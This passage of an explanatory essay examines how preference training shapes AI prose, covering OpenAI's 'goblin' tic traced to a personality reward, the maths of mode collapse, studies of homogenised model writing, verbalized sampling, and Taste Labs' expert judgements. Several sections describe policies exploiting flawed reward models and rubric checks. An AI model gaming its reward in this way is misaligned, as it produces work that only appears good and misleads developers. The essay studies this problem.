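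The ratings could also come from pretraining alone. Difficult words, sentence fragments and sudden images of the body are common in modernist poetry and experimental fiction, and rare in instruction manuals. A model that learned this association from ordinary text could treat such features as signs of literary quality before any preference training. OpenAI could test this in an afternoon by giving Heilig's sentences to the copies of the model it saved at different stages of training. If the preference for nonsense grows during preference training, the reward is probably responsible. If the preference is there from the start, the reward at most failed to remove it.

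OpenAI's disclosures don't settle the matter. Its announcement of GPT-5 describes the improvements in writing but not how OpenAI achieved them. The system card, a longer document about the model's safety, also lists writing as an improved use and describes the training data in general terms. It is more specific about sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. In a passage that *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes, OpenAI explains that it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. So OpenAI does train on scores for aspects of a model's manner, but it doesn't explain there what produced the score, and the passage isn't about prose style. According to unconfirmed press reports in 2025, OpenAI also had models grade other models' answers in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. Those reports make the use of model judges for prose more plausible, but they are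 not evidence that it happened.

### Neglect as another explanation

In January 2026 Altman offered a simpler reason for bad prose. At a town hall for developers, somebody raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* quotes him as answering, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that because its capacity is limited, it sometimes neglects one thing for another. He hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5 had.

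OpenAI's own publicity fits this account. It presented GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving one's writing. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 focused on spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, with only a brief mention of improved technical writing in the faster version of the model. In *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, Wilkins cites a review by the data scientist Mehul Gupta, who complained of a "flatter tone" and worse translation.

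Neglect and over-optimisation should affect prose differently. A policy trained too long against a flawed judge of style will tend to produce overly ornate prose, with too many metaphors. Users described GPT-5.2 as flat and clumsy, which sounds more like a model that nobody had carefully trained for prose. Altman's explanation, neglect, is therefore more likely for GPT-5.2, though it rests on his word.

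Neglect explains the earlier models less well. OpenAI had trained its fiction model for creative writing and named writing as a priority for GPT-5, and the complaint about the fiction model's story was that it tried too hard. But neglect and over-optimisation are compatible explanations, because neglect could cause over-optimisation. A team with little time for prose may leave a crude reward running and read too few of the results to notice what the policy has learned from it.

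### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's most detailed account of how it rewarded a manner of writing, describes a reward for style that did go wrong without anyone noticing. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The words appeared in metaphors, such as a "little goblin" in an otherwise normal answer. The increase was much more obvious with GPT-5.4.

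ChatGPT then let users choose among several personalities, including "Nerdy". OpenAI instructed the model to act, in this personality, as a playful, enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses, on average.

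To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. This comparison can't show whether the words themselves earned the reward, because the answers that contained them may also have been more playful in other ways. Either way, the policy learns to use whatever appears in the high-scoring outputs.

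The tic also spread beyond the Nerdy instructions, although OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had them. As creature words became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks later training contributed, because it had used some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unusual numbers of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

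This makes an accidental origin for the eyeball kick more believable. OpenAI wanted a playful style and unintentionally rewarded the goblins that came with it, and the habit continued after the setting that had produced it was gone. The post doesn't explain whether people or a model supplied the Nerdy reward, and it doesn't discuss fiction. Goblins are also much easier to trace than empty metaphors, because a program can count the word "goblin". Counting empty metaphors would require a judge that can recognize them, and Heilig's results suggest that GPT models would be poor judges.

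### The prose of the later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. Employees noticed at once when they tried it in Codex, the company's programming tool, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to keep the creatures out. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing what the model learned, and OpenAI's post includes a command for users who want to restore the creature mentions.

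Altman's promise was about writing, but most independent tests of the later models have measured how well they judge prose. Heilig tested GPT-5.4 this way and Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, and both models did poorly. In its goblin post, published three months after Altman's promise, OpenAI measured the use of creature words but did not compare GPT-5.5's prose with GPT-4.5's.

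## Why preference training makes writing more alike

A reward that scores each answer separately gives a word like "goblin" as much credit in the hundredth answer as in the first. Repeated words are one sign of homogenisation, in which texts from one model, or from different models, become more alike. Researchers call it mode collapse when a single model keeps returning to its most common answer. Faulty rewards can cause this, but the training objective can too, even when the reward model predicts readers' choices perfectly.

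### How a majority becomes nearly everyone

Suppose 60% of readers prefer style A and 40% prefer style B, and the reference model writes each equally often. A reward model that fits these choices gives A a lead of

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

Under the ideal policy, this lead multiplies the odds of A against B by

exp(0.405 / β) = (0.60 / 0.40)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the policy writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of readers who prefer it. With β at 0.1, the odds of A over B are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A 98% of the time. If only 55% of readers preferred A, the policy would write it 88% of the time. Even if the reference model had written B nine times out of ten, the policy would write A 86% of the time after training with the 60% majority.

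Always writing A is the right choice by the standard of the policy's reward. It gives 60% of readers the style they prefer, whereas mixing the styles in the readers' own proportions would do so only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always writing A is therefore better when each reader sees one text, but it is worse for the other 40% and for anyone who reads many texts and would like a change.

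A developer could raise β, but the same β applies to both matters of taste and plain faults. With β at 1, a garbled ending that 95% of readers reject would still appear 5% of the time if the reference model wrote it as often as a sound one. Lowering β removes the garbled ending but also most of style B. Training a separate reward model for each reader would stop one group's taste from overriding another's, but each policy would still narrow towards whatever its reader chose slightly more often.

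Averaging can also make different companies' models alike, even when neither company copies the other. Suppose two companies hire different raters, and both groups prefer style A by 60 to 40. Before training, the two models choose the same style half the time. After training with β at 0.1, they do so 97% of the time.

### A liking for familiar wording

The second mechanism doesn't require readers to disagree. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so preference data contain a "typicality bias" towards conventional wording. They measure how typical a text is by its probability under the reference model, and split the reward into two parts:

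r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

The first part is the text's true quality, and α is the strength of the liking for familiar text. Putting this reward into the ideal solution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The reference model's probability is raised to the power 1 + α/β. The 1 is there because training starts from that model, and the α/β is there because raters reward text to which the model already assigns high probability.

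Suppose the reference model uses two equally good wordings 60% and 40% of the time. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6. The odds in favor of the more common wording rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, so it now appears 92% of the time. A much better text can overcome this advantage, but when many texts are about equally good, as with jokes or opening lines, familiarity determines which ones the model favors.

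To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and calculated each answer's probability under two base models, which are trained only to predict the next word. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to test whether the more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 for the two models, each ±0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more probable than the other was rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

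This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but weaker evidence for the size of the exponent. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole text, summed over its tokens, whereas the estimate of α uses the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(β × number of tokens). For a 100-token passage with α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.06 instead of 6.7, and a wording that started at 60% would rise to only 61%, not 94%.

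The bias could still have a large effect on passages that are conventional throughout. By the first estimate, an advantage of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42. With β at 0.1, training would raise this factor to the tenth power, making such a passage about 33 times more likely relative to its rival than before. The estimate is therefore better evidence for a general drift towards conventional prose than for each small choice of words narrowing to a single option.

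Matching the answers on correctness also leaves other differences between them. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more helpful, in which case part of α measures real quality. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five smaller base models and found that the preferred text was more probable in about 52% to 62% of pairs. But they did not match those pairs on correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset.

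### Measuring the loss at each stage

The most direct test is to measure variety before and after preference training. Zhang and colleagues did this with Tulu 3, a family of models that Lambert and colleagues built from the base model Llama-3.1-70B and published at several stages of training. Each version wrote continuations of poems. Another model converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and near 0 for unrelated texts. The diversity score is 100 × (1 − average similarity), so a higher score means more variety.

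The base model scored 45.4 for variety, which fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. The last two versions differ only in the preference training, which roughly halved the remaining variety. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training better than any other in the literature on homogenised prose discussed here, but it covers only one model family and one task.

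It also shows that supervised fine-tuning, which came first, removed more variety than preference training did, 24.6 points against 10. Some of the base model's variety may not have been worth keeping, because base models often wander off the subject, and a poem that turns into a list of web links adds to the measured variety.

An older experiment found a smaller effect on people's own writing. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He compared essays people wrote alone, with GPT-3's suggestions, and with InstructGPT's suggestions. They measured how much the wording of key points overlapped between essays on the same topic.

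| How people wrote | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.1536 |
| With GPT-3 | 0.1578 |
| With InstructGPT | 0.1660 |

The essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model, while GPT-3 made no clear difference. The two models contributed similar amounts of text, so the result doesn't come from people accepting more of InstructGPT's suggestions. Similarity was only about 5% higher than with GPT-3. OpenAI had also given InstructGPT both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

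### A slight preference for certain words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to trace words such as "delve" and "underscore" back to human feedback. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of a small Llama model, one from before Meta's preference training and one from after, and had each write the rest. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 125 uses per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51. The increase for "nuanced", more than 8,000%, is imprecise because the earlier model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words.

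The later version had also received instruction tuning and safety training, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer these words. They had the later model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, removed versions with the most notorious words, including "delve", and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many more of the overused words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, about 90% of them in Africa, to imitate the workforce technology companies often hire.

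The version with more of the overused words won 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons, a gap of 0.096 on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, training could multiply the odds of writing such a version by 2.6. A preference too slight for any rater to notice could therefore change a model's vocabulary, though not by enough to explain an 80-fold increase in a single word.

The result is also less certain than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although the ratings cover only 30 pairs and each person rated up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and report a highly significant result, but that result comes from testing the preference against 0% instead of 50%. By their own standard error, 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

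"Nuanced" had the largest increase, yet in pairs where the wordier version contained it, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have started to stand out as a sign of AI. They also excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks or reading too fast. One of their explanations is that hurried raters use impressive words as a shortcut for judging quality, so the exclusions, though sensible in most experiments, removed many of the people most likely to do this.

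### Many models and one river

A model can give similar answers each time it receives the same request, and models from different companies can also give answers similar to each other's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every request 50 times, at a setting that allows considerable randomness. A single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82.

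Some answers shared whole phrases. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a second, smaller group of answers described time as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these similarity scores are hard to interpret without a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In the original data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time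 as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8.

At least 61% of the original study's pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. So the models do repeat ideas, but a score of 0.8 alone doesn't prove it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared it to a river and 3.3% to weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. The original description of two groups was wrong, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied. But time was an unusually favourable example, since it ranked among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

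Neither study shows how often people would choose the river. It is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a model that reproduced human writing faithfully would use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers. The people often disagreed, as they must for averaging to have an effect. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or thought the answers about equally good. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because correlations shrink when the texts being compared have similar ratings. But these errors matter in training. If a reward model wrongly scores one of two equally good texts 0.3 points higher, a policy trained with β at 0.1 will write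 it about 20 times as often as the other, assuming both were equally likely before training.

### The same habits of storytelling

Longer stories can be alike in ways that one-line metaphors can't. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories, had a language model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five models from companies in the United States and China. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories averaging about 4,750 words.

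GPT-5.1 summarised the events, characters and structure of 600 of the stories, compared the six written for each prompt and proposed questions that would distinguish their authors. Removing duplicates left 304 questions, such as whether the narrator comments on the theme or how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for every story, and its answers agreed well with people's in a check of 240 items. These are some of the largest differences.

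| Feature | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation | 38% | 81% |
| The narration names emotions outright | 29% | 8% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 28% | 7% |

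A program using 257 features of narrative and none of style distinguished human from machine stories with an average F1 of 93.2 out of 100 across the two classes. With all 304 features, it reached 96.0. Researchers then used the categories from the LAMP corpus of writers' edits to remove clichés, purple prose and other faults from 278 of Gemini's stories. Detection from narrative features fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. A reward trained on edited paragraphs may therefore improve a story's sentences without changing its familiar plot.

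Human stories were also more varied. In the space defined by the features, they lay on average about 21% further from their group's centre than a typical model's stories did from theirs. The human group includes many authors, while each machine group comes from one model. But combining the five models would add little variety, because the centres of their groups were only 4.3 units apart on average, while individual stories lay about 27 units from their own group's centre.

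Russell and colleagues also report that the human version was the rarest of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. They measured a story's rarity by its distance to the 25 most similar stories in the whole collection. Models wrote five sixths of the collection, so a machine story could be matched with many more machine stories than a human story could with human ones, which makes this result more likely.

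The prompts may also account for some of the similarity, because a prompt drawn from a finished story can set the plot or setting in advance. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) examines which of StoryScope's features are relevant to each prompt. It also cautions that StoryScope's perspective features do not fully measure who narrates a story or whose viewpoint limits what the reader learns.

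### What else could make models alike

StoryScope and *Artificial Hivemind* document the similarity but don't separate preference training from other possible causes, since neither compares finished models with their earlier versions. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data sources and training on other models' output as possibilities.

Next-word prediction would produce some repetition even without preference training. A base model trained on many texts that compare time to a river will often make the same comparison. Settings applied after training can strengthen this tendency. *Artificial Hivemind* mostly used one that limits each choice to the most probable words, up to a combined probability of 90%, which removes the rarest continuations. Shared pretraining data would also lead different companies' models to overuse the same phrases before any rater has seen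 their output. Typicality bias would then make those phrases even more common.

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for the larger drop in variety in the Tulu models, but it doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that whether variety rises or falls depends on the model and the dataset. Some models were more varied than the texts they were meant to match and others were less varied, and fine-tuning could bring both closer to those texts. A narrow set of examples teaches a narrow style, particularly if another language model wrote them, but a broad set may restore variety.

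Safety training might discourage cruel narrators or unresolved crimes, which would fit the smaller share of morally ambivalent protagonists. But Gemini set 88% of its stories in places that StoryScope classed as bleak and oppressive, so its training did little to make its fiction cheerful. Juzek and Ward list safety training among the differences between their two Llama models but do not measure its effect separately.

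In controlled training runs, Baldo and colleagues' story writer and the watercolour policies both lost variety while training on a reward. Together with the Tulu comparison, these runs make it very likely that preference training reduces variety. This evidence doesn't establish how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from preference training, and the Tulu figures suggest that for some models it is less than half.

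### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If training has concentrated a model on its most common answer without erasing the others, a different request might recover them. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, for example, five stories and the probability of each. They argue that a model asked for one joke gives its most common joke, but when asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives its most common description of the whole range of jokes. This description can approximate the base model's variety if the model can estimate the probabilities reasonably well.

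In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", and each time it wrote that Elara had vanished and her side of the bed was cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote one story about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a disc jockey collapsing in the middle of a song.

The table shows the diversity score averaged across models, and people's ratings of pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

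| Task and measure | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, diversity score | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, diversity score | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, diversity score | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the benefit comes from asking for five at once, but the probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories, at least to human readers. On factual questions with many possible answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had little or no advantage over simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities without probabilities and 87.2% with them. A small Llama model did slightly better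 with probabilities.

In the Tulu models, verbalized sampling raised the diversity score after DPO from 10.8 to about 30, two thirds of the base model's score. The model must therefore still have been able to write the alternatives after preference training, even though it seldom did when asked for one poem.

The method can lower quality. In the poetry test, the standard version lowered the average score by 4.3 points out of 100 for two smaller models and by 2.7 for two larger ones. Asking the model to reason first removed the loss for the smaller models and gave the larger ones a small gain. These scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the human readers rated only variety, so it is uncertain whether people would find the more varied poems as good. Zhang and colleagues also found that quality falls when the list gets too long. A user who needs only one story still pays for five and waits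 longer.

Rewording the request is an easier approach. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about [subject]", including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a language model could classify. But the share it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase. Some of the added variety may therefore come from different wordings of the same ideas, or from metaphors with no clear idea.

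With all these methods, a person or an automatic system still has to choose among the answers. A person can pick the story about the tax-accountant bear, which verbalized sampling produced in another test. If an automatic system passes the five stories to a reward model that scores familiar prose higher, the top-scoring story may well be the one about the bear walking through morning mist, which the language model would have written anyway.

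### Giving unusual answers more weight

A developer can instead change the training, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several ways to do this. Chung and colleagues (2025) reweight the training objective to favour unique answers. The DivPO method keeps good but rare answers when selecting training data, and Creative Preference Optimization (2025) rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

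A simplified version of the first idea shows how sensitive it can be. Return to the readers who prefer style A to style B by 60 to 40, and suppose B is the unusual style. If training counts each of B's wins w times, the fitted lead for A becomes

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.60 / (0.40 × w))

With w at 1.5, neither style leads, and the policy keeps the mixture it started with. With w at 2, B leads by 0.288. If β is 0.1, a policy that began with equal odds then writes B 95% of the time, so the extra weight has replaced one dominant style with another. To preserve a mixture, the weight would have to change during training according to how common each style currently is.

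Rewarding novelty has a similar limit. If novelty means a low probability under the reference model, the developer can add a bonus of ν × (−log π_ref) to the reward. The exponent in Zhang and colleagues' formula becomes

1 + (α − ν) / β

When ν equals α, the bonus cancels the preference for familiar text and the exponent returns to 1. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the exponent reaches zero when ν is 0.6, and the policy is then equally likely to produce common and rare texts that the reward model rates as equally good. Above 0.6, it favours the rare ones. The usable range is narrow, so a developer who doesn't know α precisely could easily miss it.

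The calculation also depends on the quality score being accurate for unusual texts, but the models that Saakyan and colleagues tested were poor at spotting phrases that did not fit their context. A novelty bonus would give such phrases extra reward for being rare. Rewarding writing for being both unusual and good is therefore safe only where people, or a judge tested on unusual writing, can still tell whether an unusual text is good.

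## Taste Labs and the sale of taste as training data

A developer who wants to reward unusual writing needs judges who can tell when it is good, and several companies now sell these judgements. Surge, which supplies the leading AI laboratories, hires poets and other published writers to compare model outputs. Traverse, a start-up, offers training data for "taste-dependent work". According to Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, leading designers and writers can earn about $50 to $250 an hour for this kind of work.

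Taste Labs, a San Francisco company focused entirely on taste, emerged from secrecy in June 2026 with $18.5 million in seed funding. Its founder, Thais Castello Branco, wants to end "AI slop", meaning generic machine-made work. AI Engineer organised a conference where she spoke, and its profile *Taste Labs* lists what the company sells to laboratories: preference datasets, experts' reasoning, rubrics, and environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score.

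Marcelo Afonseca, a founding member of Taste Labs, told Exame (2026) that the company had built relationships with the main laboratories, but he did not name them. The company's designers compare websites, presentations and apps made by models. Work on creative writing, music and film is still only planned, so anything the company has learned about taste so far comes from design. Newmoney's *Thais Castello Branco* puts the company's revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, without giving a source.

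About 1,000 designers, whom the company calls tastemakers, supply the judgements. *Kill the Slop* (Catanzaro, 2026) explains that the company first vets people for aesthetic judgement, and they then nominate others. Catanzaro works for Amplify Partners, which co-led the investment. She presents the method as a strength, arguing that taste has always spread through social approval. The method also has the circularity that critics found in Hume's account of good judges. People tend to nominate colleagues whose work they admire, so the tastemakers may agree because they already shared a taste. Castello Branco says she deliberately recruits experts in different media and styles, which should help if the first members are varied enough.

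### From "make it good" to "make it on brand"

In *Ending AI Slop*, Castello Branco (2026) explains the company's method for training models. She argues that models became good at code because a computer can run a program and check the result. Nobody can check "great design" this way, since a slide that suits a start-up may be wrong for a finance firm, and a style that looks good now may look dated in five years.

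She solves this by asking a narrower question. Her example is the website of Reducto, a software company whose designers have already chosen its colours, typography, motion and textures, so "make something great" can become "make something on brand". Taste Labs turns these elements into checks, then asks an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, to build a completely new page for the brand. The reward depends on how well the page uses the elements. If it depended on similarity to Reducto's existing pages, the agent would do best by copying one, and it would lose reward for a new combination that the designers might have liked.

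Castello Branco gives no formula, but a simple one could assign a quarter of the reward to each of the four elements. A page with the right colours, typefaces and animation but the wrong textures would then score 0.75, and the developer could see what was missing. But a page with one unreadable sentence in the right typeface, on the right background, might score 1.00. Somebody would have to add checks for legibility and layout, and then for whatever the agent exploited next. Narreddi's first watercolour reward also had a fixed list of qualities, and it produced the same clip-art flower every time.

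The checks work because people have already made the judgments of taste. Reducto's designers decided which blue looked right, and the reward only measures whether the agent used it. The nearest equivalent in prose is a publisher's house style. A program can check spelling, banned words and sentence length, and an article that passes every check can still be dull. Splitting quality into checks can therefore convey a taste that somebody has already written down, but it is little help to a novelist looking for a new voice.

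### Which judgements go to people

Castello Branco places alignment and typography near the objective end of a scale, and style, fit and creativity towards the other end. She calls choosing how to judge each quality a routing problem. Programs score the qualities that can be checked automatically, and those scores become rewards for reinforcement learning. Human experts compare designs on the rest, and their choices become preference data. She avoids relying on an LLM judge for these less objective qualities because such judges hallucinate and are vulnerable to reward hacking.

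This division is sensible, but it does not remove the learned judge from training. A policy may produce millions of designs, far more than 1,000 people can compare. If a laboratory trains a reward model on their choices, the policy can exploit that model's errors, as the story writers did. Even with DPO, the policy would learn only from the pairs that the experts saw.

Castello Branco describes asking a second expert to review the first one's choices. If they disagree about alignment, she suspects a mistake, because objects either line up or do not. She keeps both opinions when the disagreement is about style, as evidence that people like different things. This preserves information that is missing from the writing benchmarks, which include only pairs with a clear winner.

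The boundary is not always clear. Castello Branco also says that great creative work often comes from deliberately breaking rules. A designer may misalign a headline on purpose, and two experts may disagree about whether it works. Similarly, a sentence fragment may be a mistake in one story and part of the voice in another. Experts also disagree about fairly concrete matters, as the designers in the study by Zhu and colleagues often did about lettering. Some disagreements about style presumably come from carelessness too.

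Showing each expert some of the same pairs again a week later would help separate differences in taste from noise. An expert who prefers the crowded page both times probably has a taste for crowded pages, while one who keeps changing her mind is adding noise. Catanzaro says the company's software helps tastemakers make more consistent judgements. That is useful if each person becomes more consistent with herself, but making the experts agree with one another would remove the differences Castello Branco wants to keep.

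Taste Labs also asks experts to give reasons for their judgements. Castello Branco considers specific comments a sign of good data, and recommends linking each comment to the piece of code that produces the fault. The edits in the LAMP corpus had a similar advantage over upvotes. But selecting for specific comments may favour articulate people over those with better judgement. Moussa (2026), in *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, says he can hardly put his own taste into words and asks how anyone could encode it, but his choices between two designs might still be good labels.

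### A preference vector for each judge

Pooled preference data average away differences between people, and Castello Branco proposes to keep them by attaching a "preference vector" to each judge. A vector is a list of numbers. She does not specify what the numbers would measure, but the simplest personal reward model uses one number for each quality of a text:

r(j, y) = w₁(j) · f₁(y) + w₂(j) · f₂(y) + … + wₖ(j) · fₖ(y)

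Here f₁(y) to fₖ(y) measure k qualities of text y, and w₁(j) to wₖ(j) record how much judge j likes or dislikes each one. The measurements are the same for every judge, so the developer only has to learn the weights for each new judge.

Suppose two judges score writing for ornament and coherence, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). Both give coherence a weight of 2, but one gives ornament a weight of +1 and the other −1.

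| Paragraph | Judge who likes ornament | Judge who dislikes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate and coherent | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Plain and coherent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ornate and incoherent | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first two paragraphs have the same average score, although neither judge scores them equally. By the Bradley-Terry formula, one judge would choose the ornate paragraph 73% of the time and the other would choose the plain one 73% of the time. In the pooled data, the judges appear to choose between the two at random. From the vectors, the developer can see that they disagree about ornament but agree about coherence.

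Strong tastes take little data to detect. Suppose a judge compares pairs of texts that differ only in ornament. If she chooses the plain version 80% of the time, about a dozen comparisons are enough to distinguish her from someone with no preference, at two standard errors. If she chooses it 60% of the time, it takes about 100. Real pairs differ in many ways at once, so they would take more comparisons.

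Choosing the qualities is the hard part. If nobody has measured irony, no combination of weights can represent a reader's love of it. A model can learn its own set of qualities from many people's choices, but it will tend to find those on which people differ most and may miss rare tastes. Taste also depends on the occasion, as Castello Branco stresses. A reader who wants plain prose in a report may want richer prose in a novel, so one vector per person may not be enough.

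The developer must then decide whose vector to use for each customer. A tastemaker's vector fits her labels, but it doesn't show which tastemaker a customer resembles. The customer has to choose a style, supply some comparisons of his own, or accept a default. If most customers accept the default, the developer is again applying a single taste to most of them.

### Learning a person's taste from a writing sample

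Some personal reward models are designed to work without collecting comparisons from each new user. *PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reads one or a few samples of a person's writing, analyses their style, and scores two new texts by how closely each matches it. The same model is used for everyone, with different samples for each person.

To train it, the team built pairs of texts with a known right answer. The better text in each pair was either another text by the author who wrote the samples or one of those samples with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text came from another author or from a language model, which wrote either off-topic text or an imitation of the author. A large Qwen model then explained which text matched the samples and gave each text a score. The team kept only the explanations with the right answer and used them for supervised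 fine-tuning of two smaller Qwen models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The reward model then went through reinforcement learning, where it received +1 for scoring the better text higher, 0 for scoring it lower or the same, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

A personal reward model can work with as little as one text from a new user, but the shared model behind it first needed about 17,200 training pairs based on 63 other authors. Li and colleagues report that their models beat others of similar size and matched much larger ones. They tested the models on 334 pairs from five new authors, and on 439 pairs from three authors in kinds of writing absent from the training data, such as blogs and chat logs. That is enough pairs to estimate accuracy fairly for those authors, but five people are too few to show how well the models would work for another new author.

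Some of the pairs may also be easy. A sample with six words replaced by synonyms is almost a copy of the original, so a reward model could recognise it by counting shared words. An off-topic text is easy to reject without judging style. InternLM2, a general reward model not trained for this task, picked the right text in 67.8% of the test pairs from news articles, well above chance.

The larger problem is that these labels record who wrote a text, not which text the writer preferred. People often admire writing unlike their own. An accountant who writes brisk emails may love Proust, but this reward model would steer her towards fiction that sounds like her emails. The model could help a tool draft messages in a user's voice, but its accuracy does not measure how well it predicts a reader's choices. Projects that started from actual choices required far more work from one person. Branwen's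 7,429 ratings of folk tunes were not enough, and Narreddi rated 1,664 images.

### What evidence supports the product

Castello Branco claims in her talk, without giving figures, that a small amount of careful expert data gives far better results than a large amount of noisy data. She says laboratories often don't tell the company what effect its data had, so it focuses on what it can measure itself, such as who the experts are and how specific their comments are. This is understandable, but a laboratory could buy excellent comments and still see no improvement in its model.

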